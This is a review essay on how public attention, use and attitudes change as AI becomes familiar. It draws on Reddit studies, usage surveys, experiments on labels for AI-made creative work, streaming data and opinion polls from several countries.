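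In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) counted 119 Reddit posts about DeepSeek alone in the period before R1's release and 2,253 in an equal period afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, largely because heavy demand for R1 caused errors and downtime. Other users praised its price and ability, or complained that it refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects.

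Huynh and colleagues also counted weekly mentions of five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest peak, but its mentions then fell to a low, flat level and had no comparable rebound. Mentions of ChatGPT jumped when GPT-5 came out, then returned to a baseline much higher than DeepSeek's. Gemini, Google's model, drew little interest. Mentions of Claude, made by Anthropic, rose in early 2026 before either of the Claude events marked on the researchers' timeline and stayed high, so attention can evidently rise and last without a launch.

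### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT did. They used one AI system to find recurring topics and another to label each post. They then tracked each topic's share of posts from January 2023 to November 2025, to show what people were still talking about, which counting mentions does not.

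Their clearest evidence of fading novelty comes from 5,568 requests for help. In January 2023, 61% of that month's requests asked how to use ChatGPT or sought guidance, and by November 2025 that share had fallen to 26%. The share complaining that ChatGPT wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Early users were still learning what ChatGPT was, while later users had firm expectations and wrote in when it failed to meet them.

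Posts about using ChatGPT for programming or role-playing games also made up a smaller share, as did comparisons with Google Search and speculation about what AI would do next. Dai and colleagues call this domestication, a term from technology studies for how a strange invention becomes an ordinary part of life, which people then post about less.

The decline may have other causes. Programmers may have moved to specialised forums, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone with a basic question about ChatGPT can now ask ChatGPT. Both could happen as the product becomes routine, without anyone getting bored with it. Help requests average only about 155 a month, so the percentages are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

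Posts about emotional attachment increased instead. Dai and colleagues found 2,926 posts about companionship with ChatGPT and 2,253 about using it for emotional support or therapy, with only 364 in both groups. Both topics had appeared by March 2023 but began to climb in May 2024, almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o, which many users found warmer and more personal. The timing suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed, but OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024 and a more natural voice in July, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the rise.

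These posts are also out of proportion to how often people use ChatGPT this way. Using OpenAI's data, Chatterji and colleagues estimated that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional matters. People can post more about a rare use that moves them than about a common one that no longer surprises them, so a drop in posts about programming doesn't mean that fewer people program with ChatGPT.

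### What brings attention back

One thing that revives attention is a new kind of ability. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, followed about 122,000 conversations in 80 Reddit forums for creative work and AI tools. In October 2023 OpenAI built its image generator DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT, so that users could ask for pictures in the middle of a chat. Within conversations where people shared resources and advice, mentions of the two products changed as follows:

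| | September 2023 | October 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 6 | 211 | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 70 | 171 | 62 |

By December, mentions of ChatGPT had returned to their starting level, while DALL·E 3 still had eleven times as many mentions as in September. If mentions of DALL·E 3 were falling towards zero by a constant fraction each week, their half-life would be a little over five weeks. Two data points are far too few to establish that curve, but interest in a new tool clearly outlasts interest in a headline on Digg.

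Reddit conversations about what AI can and can't do rose from 17 a month to 285 when ChatGPT came out, and there were still 291 in February 2023. They then fell by more than 65% between April and June. Much of that drop probably had nothing to do with AI, because Reddit users were protesting at the time against Reddit's new charges for access to its data, and conversations about AI ethics and practical tool use fell too.

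Attention also returns when people have seen an ability they can't use yet, though they are unhappy about the wait. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used language models to label 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums by theme and tone, and compared the periods before and after each major release. After the launch of GPT-4o, the share of posts about the gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, more than any other theme around any release. OpenAI had demonstrated live voice conversation and video, and users wanted to know why they didn't have these features.

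Anthropic's Claude 4 had the best reception. The share of positive posts rose by 5.3 percentage points and the share of negative ones fell by 10.5. Anthropic made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available at the same time, and mentions of it rose from 13 to 64 in samples of 100 posts taken before and after the release. Users were responding to the tool as well as the model.

A shock in the wider world can affect attention more than any ability does. R1 had the same abilities on 27 January 2025 as on the 20th, but in between, its app reached the top of the App Store and investors panicked, which made DeepSeek a story for people who never read about AI models. Scandals can also draw attention. Huynh and colleagues recorded jumps in mentions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over a scandal about sexual images of children, and in mentions of Claude over its military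 use.

Attention also revives when people lose something they relied on. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and r/ChatGPT received 4,898 posts in about a week, roughly five times its usual rate. Dai and colleagues found that 27% of these posts expressed hatred or frustration toward a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints involved emotional attachment or support.

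Rahimzadeh and colleagues saw the same backlash across more forums. The negative share rose by 10.3 points and the positive share fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release they studied. Some users mourned a companion, and others reported that the new model had disrupted their writing or coding. GPT-5.1, released in November, brought a partial recovery. Complaints about removed features and lost trust dropped sharply, but the mood improved mainly because people stopped being angry, with little sign of new enthusiasm.

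Many of the people who protested during the GPT-5 episode had never become indifferent to GPT-4o. They used it daily and had only stopped remarking on it. The new release revived interest in the older model, but because these users had cared about it all along, the revival was not simply dishabituation. Attention can fall to a low level while attachment grows, and the attachment may become visible only when the model is withdrawn.

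The Reddit results also suggest that familiarity alone does not make opinion more negative, because opinions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models moved in opposite directions. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46% between late 2022 and late 2025, while the share for Anthropic's fell from 49% to 27% in the two years from late 2023. Reddit's users are more technical than the general public. The researchers also compared long periods (an average of 104 days for Google's releases), so they may have missed reactions that lasted only a few days.

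### Is use falling too?

Fewer posts about a product can also mean that people have abandoned it. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* (2026) makes this case with a survey of 1,008 people by TechRadar's parent company, Future, which found that heavy chatbot use had dropped by 31% in a year.

The 31% is a relative change, from about 20% of people using chatbots several times a day to 14%. The share who never use them rose from about 24% to 30%. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a six-point drop between two samples of about a thousand, but a change in who answered might explain some of it. Readers of Future's publications are about twice as likely as other people to use AI every day, and 21% of them use it several times a day. If non-readers do so at about half that rate, readers made up a third of the 2026 sample. For the mix of respondents to explain the whole fall, they would need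 to have been about nine tenths of the previous year's sample. That seems unlikely, so some of the fall may be real.

TechRadar's *A third of people say they're now using generative AI daily*, which covers an earlier Future survey, suggests a possible explanation. Over 40% of generative AI users in that survey had started within the previous six months. Many were probably still trying everything out, and some probably used AI less once they had satisfied their curiosity. If so, Future's surveys captured a drop in use as the novelty wore off.

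By contrast, OpenAI found that ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day after six months, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest. But an average can rise while many people stop using the product, if the rest use it much more. Suppose ten people each send ten messages a day, and six months later four have stopped and the other six send 25 each. The average across all ten has risen by half, from 10 to 15, and a survey would correctly show that 40% had quit.

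Other surveys mostly show growth, though not all of them can detect a decline. Deloitte found that 63% of UK adults had used a generative AI application, up from about 46% a year earlier. That share can hardly fall, because it includes people who tried an application once and gave up. Pew Research Center asked about frequency in February 2026 and found that about a quarter of US adults used chatbots daily, and 16% did so several times a day or more. The 16% is close to Future's 14%, so the two surveys give similar estimates of the share of heavy users. It remains unclear whether that share used to be higher.

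Pew also asked the half of adults who don't use chatbots why not. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start in the next year. The pool of potential new users in the US may therefore be shrinking, and with it the number of excited first-week posts.

Weekly user counts are a better test of abandonment, because they exclude people who have stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026), citing The Information, put the figure at almost a billion in late July, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. By 2 November it had reached 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Growth was slow for half a year, then sped up around the time OpenAI released GPT-6 in early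 September. The timing is consistent with the release reviving use, but it does not rule out other causes.

More people are also paying for ChatGPT. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, compared with about 60 million individual and business customers in February. These are OpenAI's own numbers, and the company has an interest in showing growth, but a subscription is a better sign of lasting interest than a visit because it costs money every month.

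Growth in AI use at work seems to come increasingly from people doing more with it. A Gallup survey suggests that the share of workers who use AI is levelling off, according to TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?* In the survey, 69% of leaders used it, compared with 40% of individual contributors. Yet Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that businesses on ChatGPT's paid plans sent 1.4 times as many requests per active user in late November 2026 as in April, and 3.5 times as many to the most advanced models. Across 19 kinds of department, use of the advanced models tended to grow faster where they had improved more on a test of professional tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so better models explain only a small part of the difference between departments.

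Most likely, some casual users in rich countries have cut back while overall use has grown. People can talk less about a capability and still use it heavily, as they have with image generation. On the Reddit forums Liu and colleagues studied, mentions of DALL·E 3 fell by two thirds in the two months after it was added to ChatGPT. Three years later, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), ChatGPT's users were making 1.5 billion images a week.

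## Interest in AI-made content once it is common

People can make images with ChatGPT every week without wanting to look at other people's. Two effects can pull audience interest in AI-made pictures, videos, music and text in opposite directions. The novelty premium raises interest at first and should shrink as people become familiar with AI. People may also value a work less when they learn that a machine made it, and this disclosure penalty could stay the same however familiar AI becomes.

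Early curiosity about AI-made content can hide part of the penalty readers give it. Suppose readers rate a story 4 points lower when they learn that AI wrote it, because it seems less authentic, but in the first year curiosity adds back 3 points. An experiment that compares an AI label with a human one will measure a penalty of 1 point. Two years later, when the curiosity has gone, the same experiment will measure 4 points, although readers disapprove as much as before. The results would be the same if readers had never been curious and their disapproval had quadrupled.

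### What an AI label costs a story

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reports one of the first such experiments after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers had 1,383 Americans each read a short piece by ChatGPT about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa. They told some readers that ChatGPT had written it and others that "an author" had. The label made no significant difference to ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment. When they repeated the test on 1,342 people with poems about regret, memory and impermanence, readers who thought a poet had written the poem rated it slightly higher on all three. Most of the gap came from first-person poems, and it seemed smaller among people who knew tools like ChatGPT well. The researchers therefore suggested that it might shrink as people become familiar with such tools.

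The penalty for labeling creative writing as AI-made did not wane between March 2023 and June 2024. Raj, Berg and Seamans' finished paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General, covers 16 preregistered experiments run over that period with 27,491 participants. The label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The researchers tried to change the size of the penalty by varying the characters, giving the AI a name and a picture, describing it as a tool used by people, and having participants read about its abilities first. None of these changed the penalty reliably, and the early hint about familiarity did not hold up either.

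In the last experiment, Raj and colleagues used five prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, almost certainly written without AI. Readers rated a story lower by almost exactly the same amount whether they believed that an AI had written it or that a person had written it with an AI's help. Bad AI writing can't explain that result, and neither can boredom during the experiment, since each person rated only one story. Some readers may, however, have arrived already tired of AI writing.

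The penalty most likely arises because readers find stories labelled as AI-made less authentic. Whenever the researchers asked how authentic a story seemed, the label had no significant negative effect once the answers were taken into account. This doesn't prove the explanation, because someone who dislikes a story for another reason may also call it inauthentic. But if it is right, there is no obvious reason for familiarity to reduce the penalty, since readers can get used to AI stories without finding them more authentic.

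Novelty may also have raised interest in AI-made writing at first, but the evidence is weak. The first experiment found no penalty, and the second found one mainly for first-person poems. A later experiment with prose found a penalty in both the first and third person. Raj and colleagues mention fading novelty as a possible reason, but they had also switched from abstract poems to narrative stories and from an older ChatGPT to GPT-4. The series ended two and a half years ago, and Michigan Ross calls it an open question whether the penalty will last.

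People may rate a story lower and still be willing to read another. In one of the experiments, 864 readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI label had no significant effect on that choice, even when the AI had a name and a face, which lowered its ratings.

The penalty for pictures seems less uniform. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025), a meta-analysis by De Rooij, found that people saw moderately less meaning in art when they believed AI had made it. It covers experiments published from January 2017 to September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*. Results varied so much that De Rooij thinks the bias is unlikely to be permanent. They also varied with age, which De Rooij takes as a sign of a generational shift. That may be right, but young and old people differ in many ways, and comparing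 them doesn't show that anyone's view has changed.

### Labels on social media

Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, describes two online experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School. Almost 700 participants saw posts with a label that called them human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated, while the posts themselves stayed the same. Some were emotional, like a travel influencer's sunset, and others informative, like an account of a product's features. Compared with the human label, emotional engagement fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

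| | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional posts | 24 | 46 |
| Informative posts | 13 | 27 |

The drop was about 13 points smaller when people saw an emotional post before learning that AI had enhanced it. For fully AI-generated posts, the timing made no difference. The sizes of these drops can't be compared with the 6.2% for stories, because the two teams measured different things. The Copenhagen participants forgave AI assistance more readily than the story readers did. "AI-enhanced" may suggest light polishing, while the story readers were told that the writer had used an AI model to write.

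Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) also found the penalty outside the laboratory, in engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced AI disclosures. Their experiments suggest that viewers feel less connected to a creator who seems to have made less effort, and that signs of effort reduce the penalty.

On many platforms, though, viewers rarely notice the label. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required certain AI-made content to be clearly identified. If platforms respond with more conspicuous labels, engagement with the content could drop even if tastes stay the same, and someone looking only at view counts might mistake the drop for fading novelty.

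### A video feed with 400 million users

*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is based on what people watched in an ordinary feed on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. The study covers only one channel, Local Life, where the platform had introduced its own AI video tool in early 2024. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the tool, and about 30% of its videos were AI-made.

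For April and May 2025, the researchers matched 47,288 viewings of AI-made videos with viewings of human-made ones. The viewers in each pair were of the same sex, age group and city and had similar viewing histories, and the videos came from similar creators on the same day. The platform counts a "valid view" when someone watches for seven seconds, or to the end of a shorter video. AI-made videos got valid views 7.6 percentage points less often, and people finished them 2.7 points less often.

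Both gaps probably understate the difference in interest. AI videos averaged 21 seconds and human ones 41, and shorter videos are easier to finish. Some of the "human" videos were also probably AI-made, because a commercial detector flagged 24% of a sample that the platform had not marked as AI. If the detector was right about those, and viewers liked them no better than the marked ones, the true gap in valid views would be about 10 points (7.6 divided by 0.76).

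Among 178,854 matched pairs of videos, the AI video also typically reached 90% of its first month's showings two days earlier than its match, and the platform showed it 59 fewer times. These differences may not mean that viewers tired of AI videos faster, because the recommendation system decides how often to show a video. The system gave new AI videos fewer showings when more of them arrived, and two versions of it showed similar viewers different amounts of AI content. Showings are therefore a poor measure of what people want.

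Creators made up the difference by uploading more videos. In 2,497 matched pairs, the creator who had adopted AI typically uploaded four more over the two months than the one who had not, and total views were about the same. AI content can therefore get many views in total even if each item attracts less interest.

Shi and colleagues found that viewers' preference for human-made videos persisted through all 61 days. But the tool was already over a year old, so any extra interest due to novelty could have faded before they started measuring. The study also doesn't establish whether people watched less because they recognised AI or because the videos were worse. Four of the ten researchers work for Kuaishou, the video platform, which invests heavily in AI video. The company has little reason to exaggerate viewers' preference for human work, so that finding is fairly credible. I am more cautious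 about the finding that the recommendation system keeps viewers satisfied as AI videos multiply, because it suits the company.

### Music that few people play

Deezer, a streaming company based in Paris, has counted AI-made tracks with its own detector since the beginning of 2025. The figures below come from Deezer (2025) and two of its 2026 publications, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* and *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

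| | November 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks uploaded per day | over 50,000 | almost 75,000 | nearly 90,000 |
| Share of daily uploads | 34% | 44% | over 50% on peak days |
| Share of all streams | about 0.5% | 1–3% | 1–3% |
| Fraudulent share of AI streams | up to 70% | 85% (in 2025) | up to 85% (in 2025) |

Fraudulent streams don't measure listeners' interest. If 70% of the 0.5% were fraudulent, real plays of AI music made up about 0.15% of all streams in late 2025. If 85% of the 1–3% were fraudulent in 2026, real plays made up between 0.15% and 0.45%. Real listening may therefore have stayed level or as much as tripled while daily uploads rose by about 80%, but in either case it was tiny compared with the supply.

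Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must lower the numbers. On other services, people seem to pick up some AI music without realising it. Deezer (2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in its survey thought they had none. One track is not much, but it suggests that listeners don't always avoid unlabelled AI music.

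The same survey comes closest to measuring novelty interest over time. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer in 2025 and again in 2026. Among streaming users, the share who would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity fell from 66% to 61%, and the share who wanted to filter it out fell from 45% to 41%. The share of all respondents who said they had never heard any such music fell by 7 points to 32%.

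Some people probably satisfied their curiosity, and AI music became both a little less exciting and a little less objectionable. With samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation for either decline. But two surveys a year apart can't show how quickly reactions fade or where they level off, and a question about listening once provides little evidence about whether people would listen again.

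### Is the material too alike?

If audiences are tiring of sameness and not of AI itself, AI-made material should be more alike than human work. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on web pages that the Internet Archive saved between August 2022 and May 2025. A detector classed about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. A program then scored how close in meaning pairs of pages were, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. AI pages averaged 0.0701 and other pages 0.0526, so the AI pages scored 33% higher. Both scores are close to 0, however, so two AI pages picked at random still have little in common.

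Dolezal and colleagues found no significant narrowing of writing style as AI text spread, though 83% of the US adults they surveyed leaned towards believing that a uniform voice was replacing individual styles. With only 33 months of data, they could have missed a modest effect. People who rarely used AI were more likely than regular users to believe in such harms, the opposite of what one would expect if heavy exposure to AI text made people notice its sameness.

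AI-made content can also become more repetitive over time. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and their human owners steer them. They measured how much an agent's posts within a week differed in meaning, with higher scores for posts that differed more. Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. A Reddit user's posts within a week averaged 0.79, and an agent's averaged 0.49. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' scores did not fall. A reader who followed a typical agent would find less and less that was new in its posts, even if her appetite for novelty stayed the same.

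About 13% of agents avoided this, ranking in the top fifth both for the variety of their own posts and for their difference from other agents. Their owners tended to supply more varied material. If readers lose interest because of sameness, they should stay interested in these agents for longer. Lai and colleagues did not measure readers' interest, though, and people can notice repetition without minding it. Nearly two thirds of the 53 owners they surveyed often saw different agents make the same point. One owner who had noticed his agent's range narrowing still "didn't really care too much about what it was saying".

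AI videos' similarity to one another could explain some of the weaker interest in them, but similarity can't explain the disclosure penalty in experiments where the text is identical and only the label changes. At most, repetitive AI writing that readers have seen elsewhere may have led them to expect little from text labeled as AI-made.

### Evidence that would show a premium

To measure a novelty premium, a researcher would have to compare people's interest in works of equal quality when the capability was new and when it was common. Quality has to be equal because generators keep improving, so the Chinese painters' reports of numbness can't settle whether a novelty premium exists.

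The simplest design would show the same works to new groups of similar people every year, with each work labelled at random as AI-made or human-made. The researcher would record which works people opened and how they rated them afterwards. Curiosity should mostly affect which works people open, while a judgement that AI-made work is inauthentic should also lower their ratings. The two measures together could therefore help to separate fading curiosity from a growing objection to AI-made work.

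No existing study observes what people actually choose over a long period while keeping the material the same. Raj and colleagues tested labels over 15 months but kept changing the texts. Shi and colleagues recorded real viewing but compared viewers' preferences over only two months. Deezer repeated its question but asked people what they would do and did not observe what they did.

A partial test would still be easy to run. The prize-winning stories that Raj and colleagues used are as good now as they were in 2024, so another team could label them the same way and ask new readers the same questions. But the earlier measurement dates from about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, when much of the initial curiosity may already have faded.

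## Alarm about AI as people grow used to it

Curiosity about AI-made work probably shrinks as the work becomes common, and it seems reasonable to expect the same of fear. People who once worried about a machine that could write might worry less after using it every day for two years. Three older accounts of public fear suggest this, though none quite implies that familiarity makes people calm.

### Why fear might fade

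*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviewed studies in which ordinary people rated dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power and pesticides, on many qualities. The ratings mostly reflected two factors. One was dread, meaning how uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed the harm seemed. The other was how unknown the hazard was, which included being new, invisible or slow to do damage. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Familiarity should make a hazard less unknown, but people can still dread it, as they do nuclear weapons after decades of knowing about them.

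The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, in which experts know about a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people are eager to solve the problem until they see what a solution would cost. Interest eventually declines and stays low, with occasional revivals. Downs thought that a problem that had been through the cycle would still get more attention than one that hadn't. His cycle mainly concerns attention, and people can lose interest in pollution while still believing that the air is dirty.

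The psychologist Amy Orben argued in 2020 that panics about new technologies follow a cycle. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) summarises its four stages. First, concern builds up as people blame the technology for a worrying change in society. Second, politicians pay researchers to study it. Third, the researchers start from scratch instead of building on work about earlier technologies. Finally, a newer technology sets off the next panic. Fear of radio gave way to fear of later media in this way. But chatbots, video generators and AI agents are all called AI, so a poll about "AI" could show steady alarm even if people kept forgetting one worry and taking up another.

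If these accounts apply to AI, alarm should rise after a striking release and then fall as people get to know the product, though perhaps not back to its earlier level.

### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) ran the same survey in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT's release, with 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. They told respondents that AI meant systems in use today, such as voice assistants and facial recognition, not the superhuman machines in films.

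Acceptance of AI fell on average across the seven decisions. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share calling it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The share saying that only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%. The average acceptance score dropped significantly for four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both counts).

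People's willingness to let AI make a decision depended more on the type of decision than on the year of the survey. In both surveys, people were least willing to let AI release prisoners, end therapy or choose job candidates, and much more willing to let it detect fake news or set insurance premiums. But they also became warier of the milder uses. On a scale where higher scores mean more human control, the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans.

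Some groups changed much more than others. For medical diagnosis, the average acceptance scores, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable), were:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General education only | 2.68 | 2.40 |
| University degree | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 |

The gap between graduates and people with only a general education grew from 0.29 to 0.52. In the less educated group, the share who wanted only humans to make diagnoses rose from 18% to 31%. French speakers moved furthest on ending therapy. The share of them who wanted a human-only decision rose from 30% in 2022 to 56% in 2023, while the share of German speakers rose from 28% to 32%.

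None of the seven decisions involves a chatbot, so it is odd that ChatGPT's arrival would make people warier of using AI for them. People may have become more nervous about all kinds of AI, which would fit sensitisation. They may also have learned from ChatGPT's mistakes that AI can be confidently wrong, which would be a sensible reason not to use it for diagnoses. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. But the researchers asked about ChatGPT only in 2023, so they can't tell whether people who had tried it changed their minds more than those who hadn't.

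Baumann and colleagues found an association, but they can't show that ChatGPT caused it, because much else happened in those 17 months. They also took only two measurements, the second eight months after ChatGPT's release, and acceptance may have recovered since.

### Six years of American polls

The American record is longer. Pew Research Center has asked US adults every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results:

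| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between Pew's December 2022 survey, taken about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and its survey the following summer. The rise came while the first burst of excitement was dying down. Concern has stayed within two points of its new level since, and excitement has halved.

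The plateau in concern is hard to reconcile with fading fear. If novelty had caused the whole 14-point rise and its effect had halved each year, concern would have fallen to about 45% in 2024 and 40% in 2026. Actual concern was 51% and 52%. Either the alarm of 2023 had little to do with novelty, or new causes of alarm have replaced the old ones as fast as they faded. Pew's yearly totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

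Meanwhile, many more people were getting used to AI. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of US adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a March poll, also reports that use of AI is increasing while opinions of it become more negative.

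Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same sort of trend. But AI use and alarm about AI can both rise nationally even if using AI makes no one more alarmed. For example, a man who never uses AI might become alarmed by the news in the same month that his neighbour starts using a chatbot and likes it. Both national figures would then rise, though using AI alarmed neither person.

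Age is better evidence of whether familiarity calms people, because young adults took up ChatGPT first. They are also the most likely to think that AI will be bad for society and for them personally (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*), the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity were calming. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, a majority for the first time, and that 73% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. Young adults have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health, according to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026).

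Familiarity could still be calming some people under 30. The membership of that age group changed somewhat between 2022 and 2026, and people in it have more of their careers ahead of them than older adults do.

### The wording of the question

Other questions have shorter histories, and pollsters word them differently. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, but the size of the positive group varied widely. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and only 9% chose the positive answer in each poll. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 42% said that AI was good for society and 57% that it was bad (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). Those two answers account for nearly everyone, so people with mixed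 feelings had to pick a side. Plotting the 9% and the 42% on one chart would therefore show a large rise in enthusiasm that never happened.

In 2026, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and, for the AP-NORC poll, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

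| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 8% |

All three polls show a clear majority who want AI to go slower. Their figures aren't directly comparable, though, so the column doesn't show that this share rose and then fell. Pew, for instance, counted 16% as not sure, and without them its "too fast" share would be 75%.

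In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) reports pessimism about jobs and economic inequality across 37 countries outside the United States, and a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general.

### A Dutch search for panic

Dubèl and colleagues looked for the beginning of a panic in the Netherlands and didn't find one. They surveyed members of an online panel about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750. Their survey followed the same people over time, unlike Pew's published series. They also analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from the same period.

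The share of Dutch respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%. Those who had heard of it rated whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7), and the averages in the four rounds were 3.58, 3.32, 3.54 and 3.59. Opinion was slightly negative at the start, dipped in the spring and was back at its starting level by the autumn. After accounting for each person's previous answer, the researchers found a small drift towards "better". People also came to expect a slightly smaller effect on society.

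The spring dip looks like a brief rise in alarm, but it was only a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. It may also reflect a change in who answered, because each round added people who had only just heard of ChatGPT.

To test whether the news was frightening people, Dubèl and colleagues estimated each person's exposure to ChatGPT coverage from how often they read each outlet and the number and tone of its articles. People with more exposure were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed, with a predicted chance of 54% for someone well above average exposure and 45% for someone well below. The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on people's opinions. The exposure measure is crude because it relies on reading habits that people reported only once, at the start. But it did predict who would hear about ChatGPT, so a large effect of tone would probably have shown up.

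The Dutch result seems to contradict the American and Swiss ones, since all three cover 2023, but differences in the questions could explain this. Dubèl and colleagues asked about ChatGPT, which people could try themselves, while Pew asked about AI in daily life and Baumann and colleagues asked about AI making decisions about people. People can think ChatGPT is harmless and still be afraid of AI. The Dutch team also measured expectations about society rather than worry. They say a panic may still come, perhaps once children use chatbots widely, because past panics have often been about the young.

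### Reading about breakthroughs

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) describes an experiment conducted with 1,491 US adults in March and April 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read three short news excerpts about advances in either AI or other science, one each on language, medicine and romantic relationships. Participants then rated how much they trusted each advance.

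People trusted the AI advances less in every field, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers typically spread, so a gap of 1.22 is very large.) Fear was the most important explanation the researchers tested for the gap in language, but it hardly mattered in medicine, where people were simply less excited by the AI advance.

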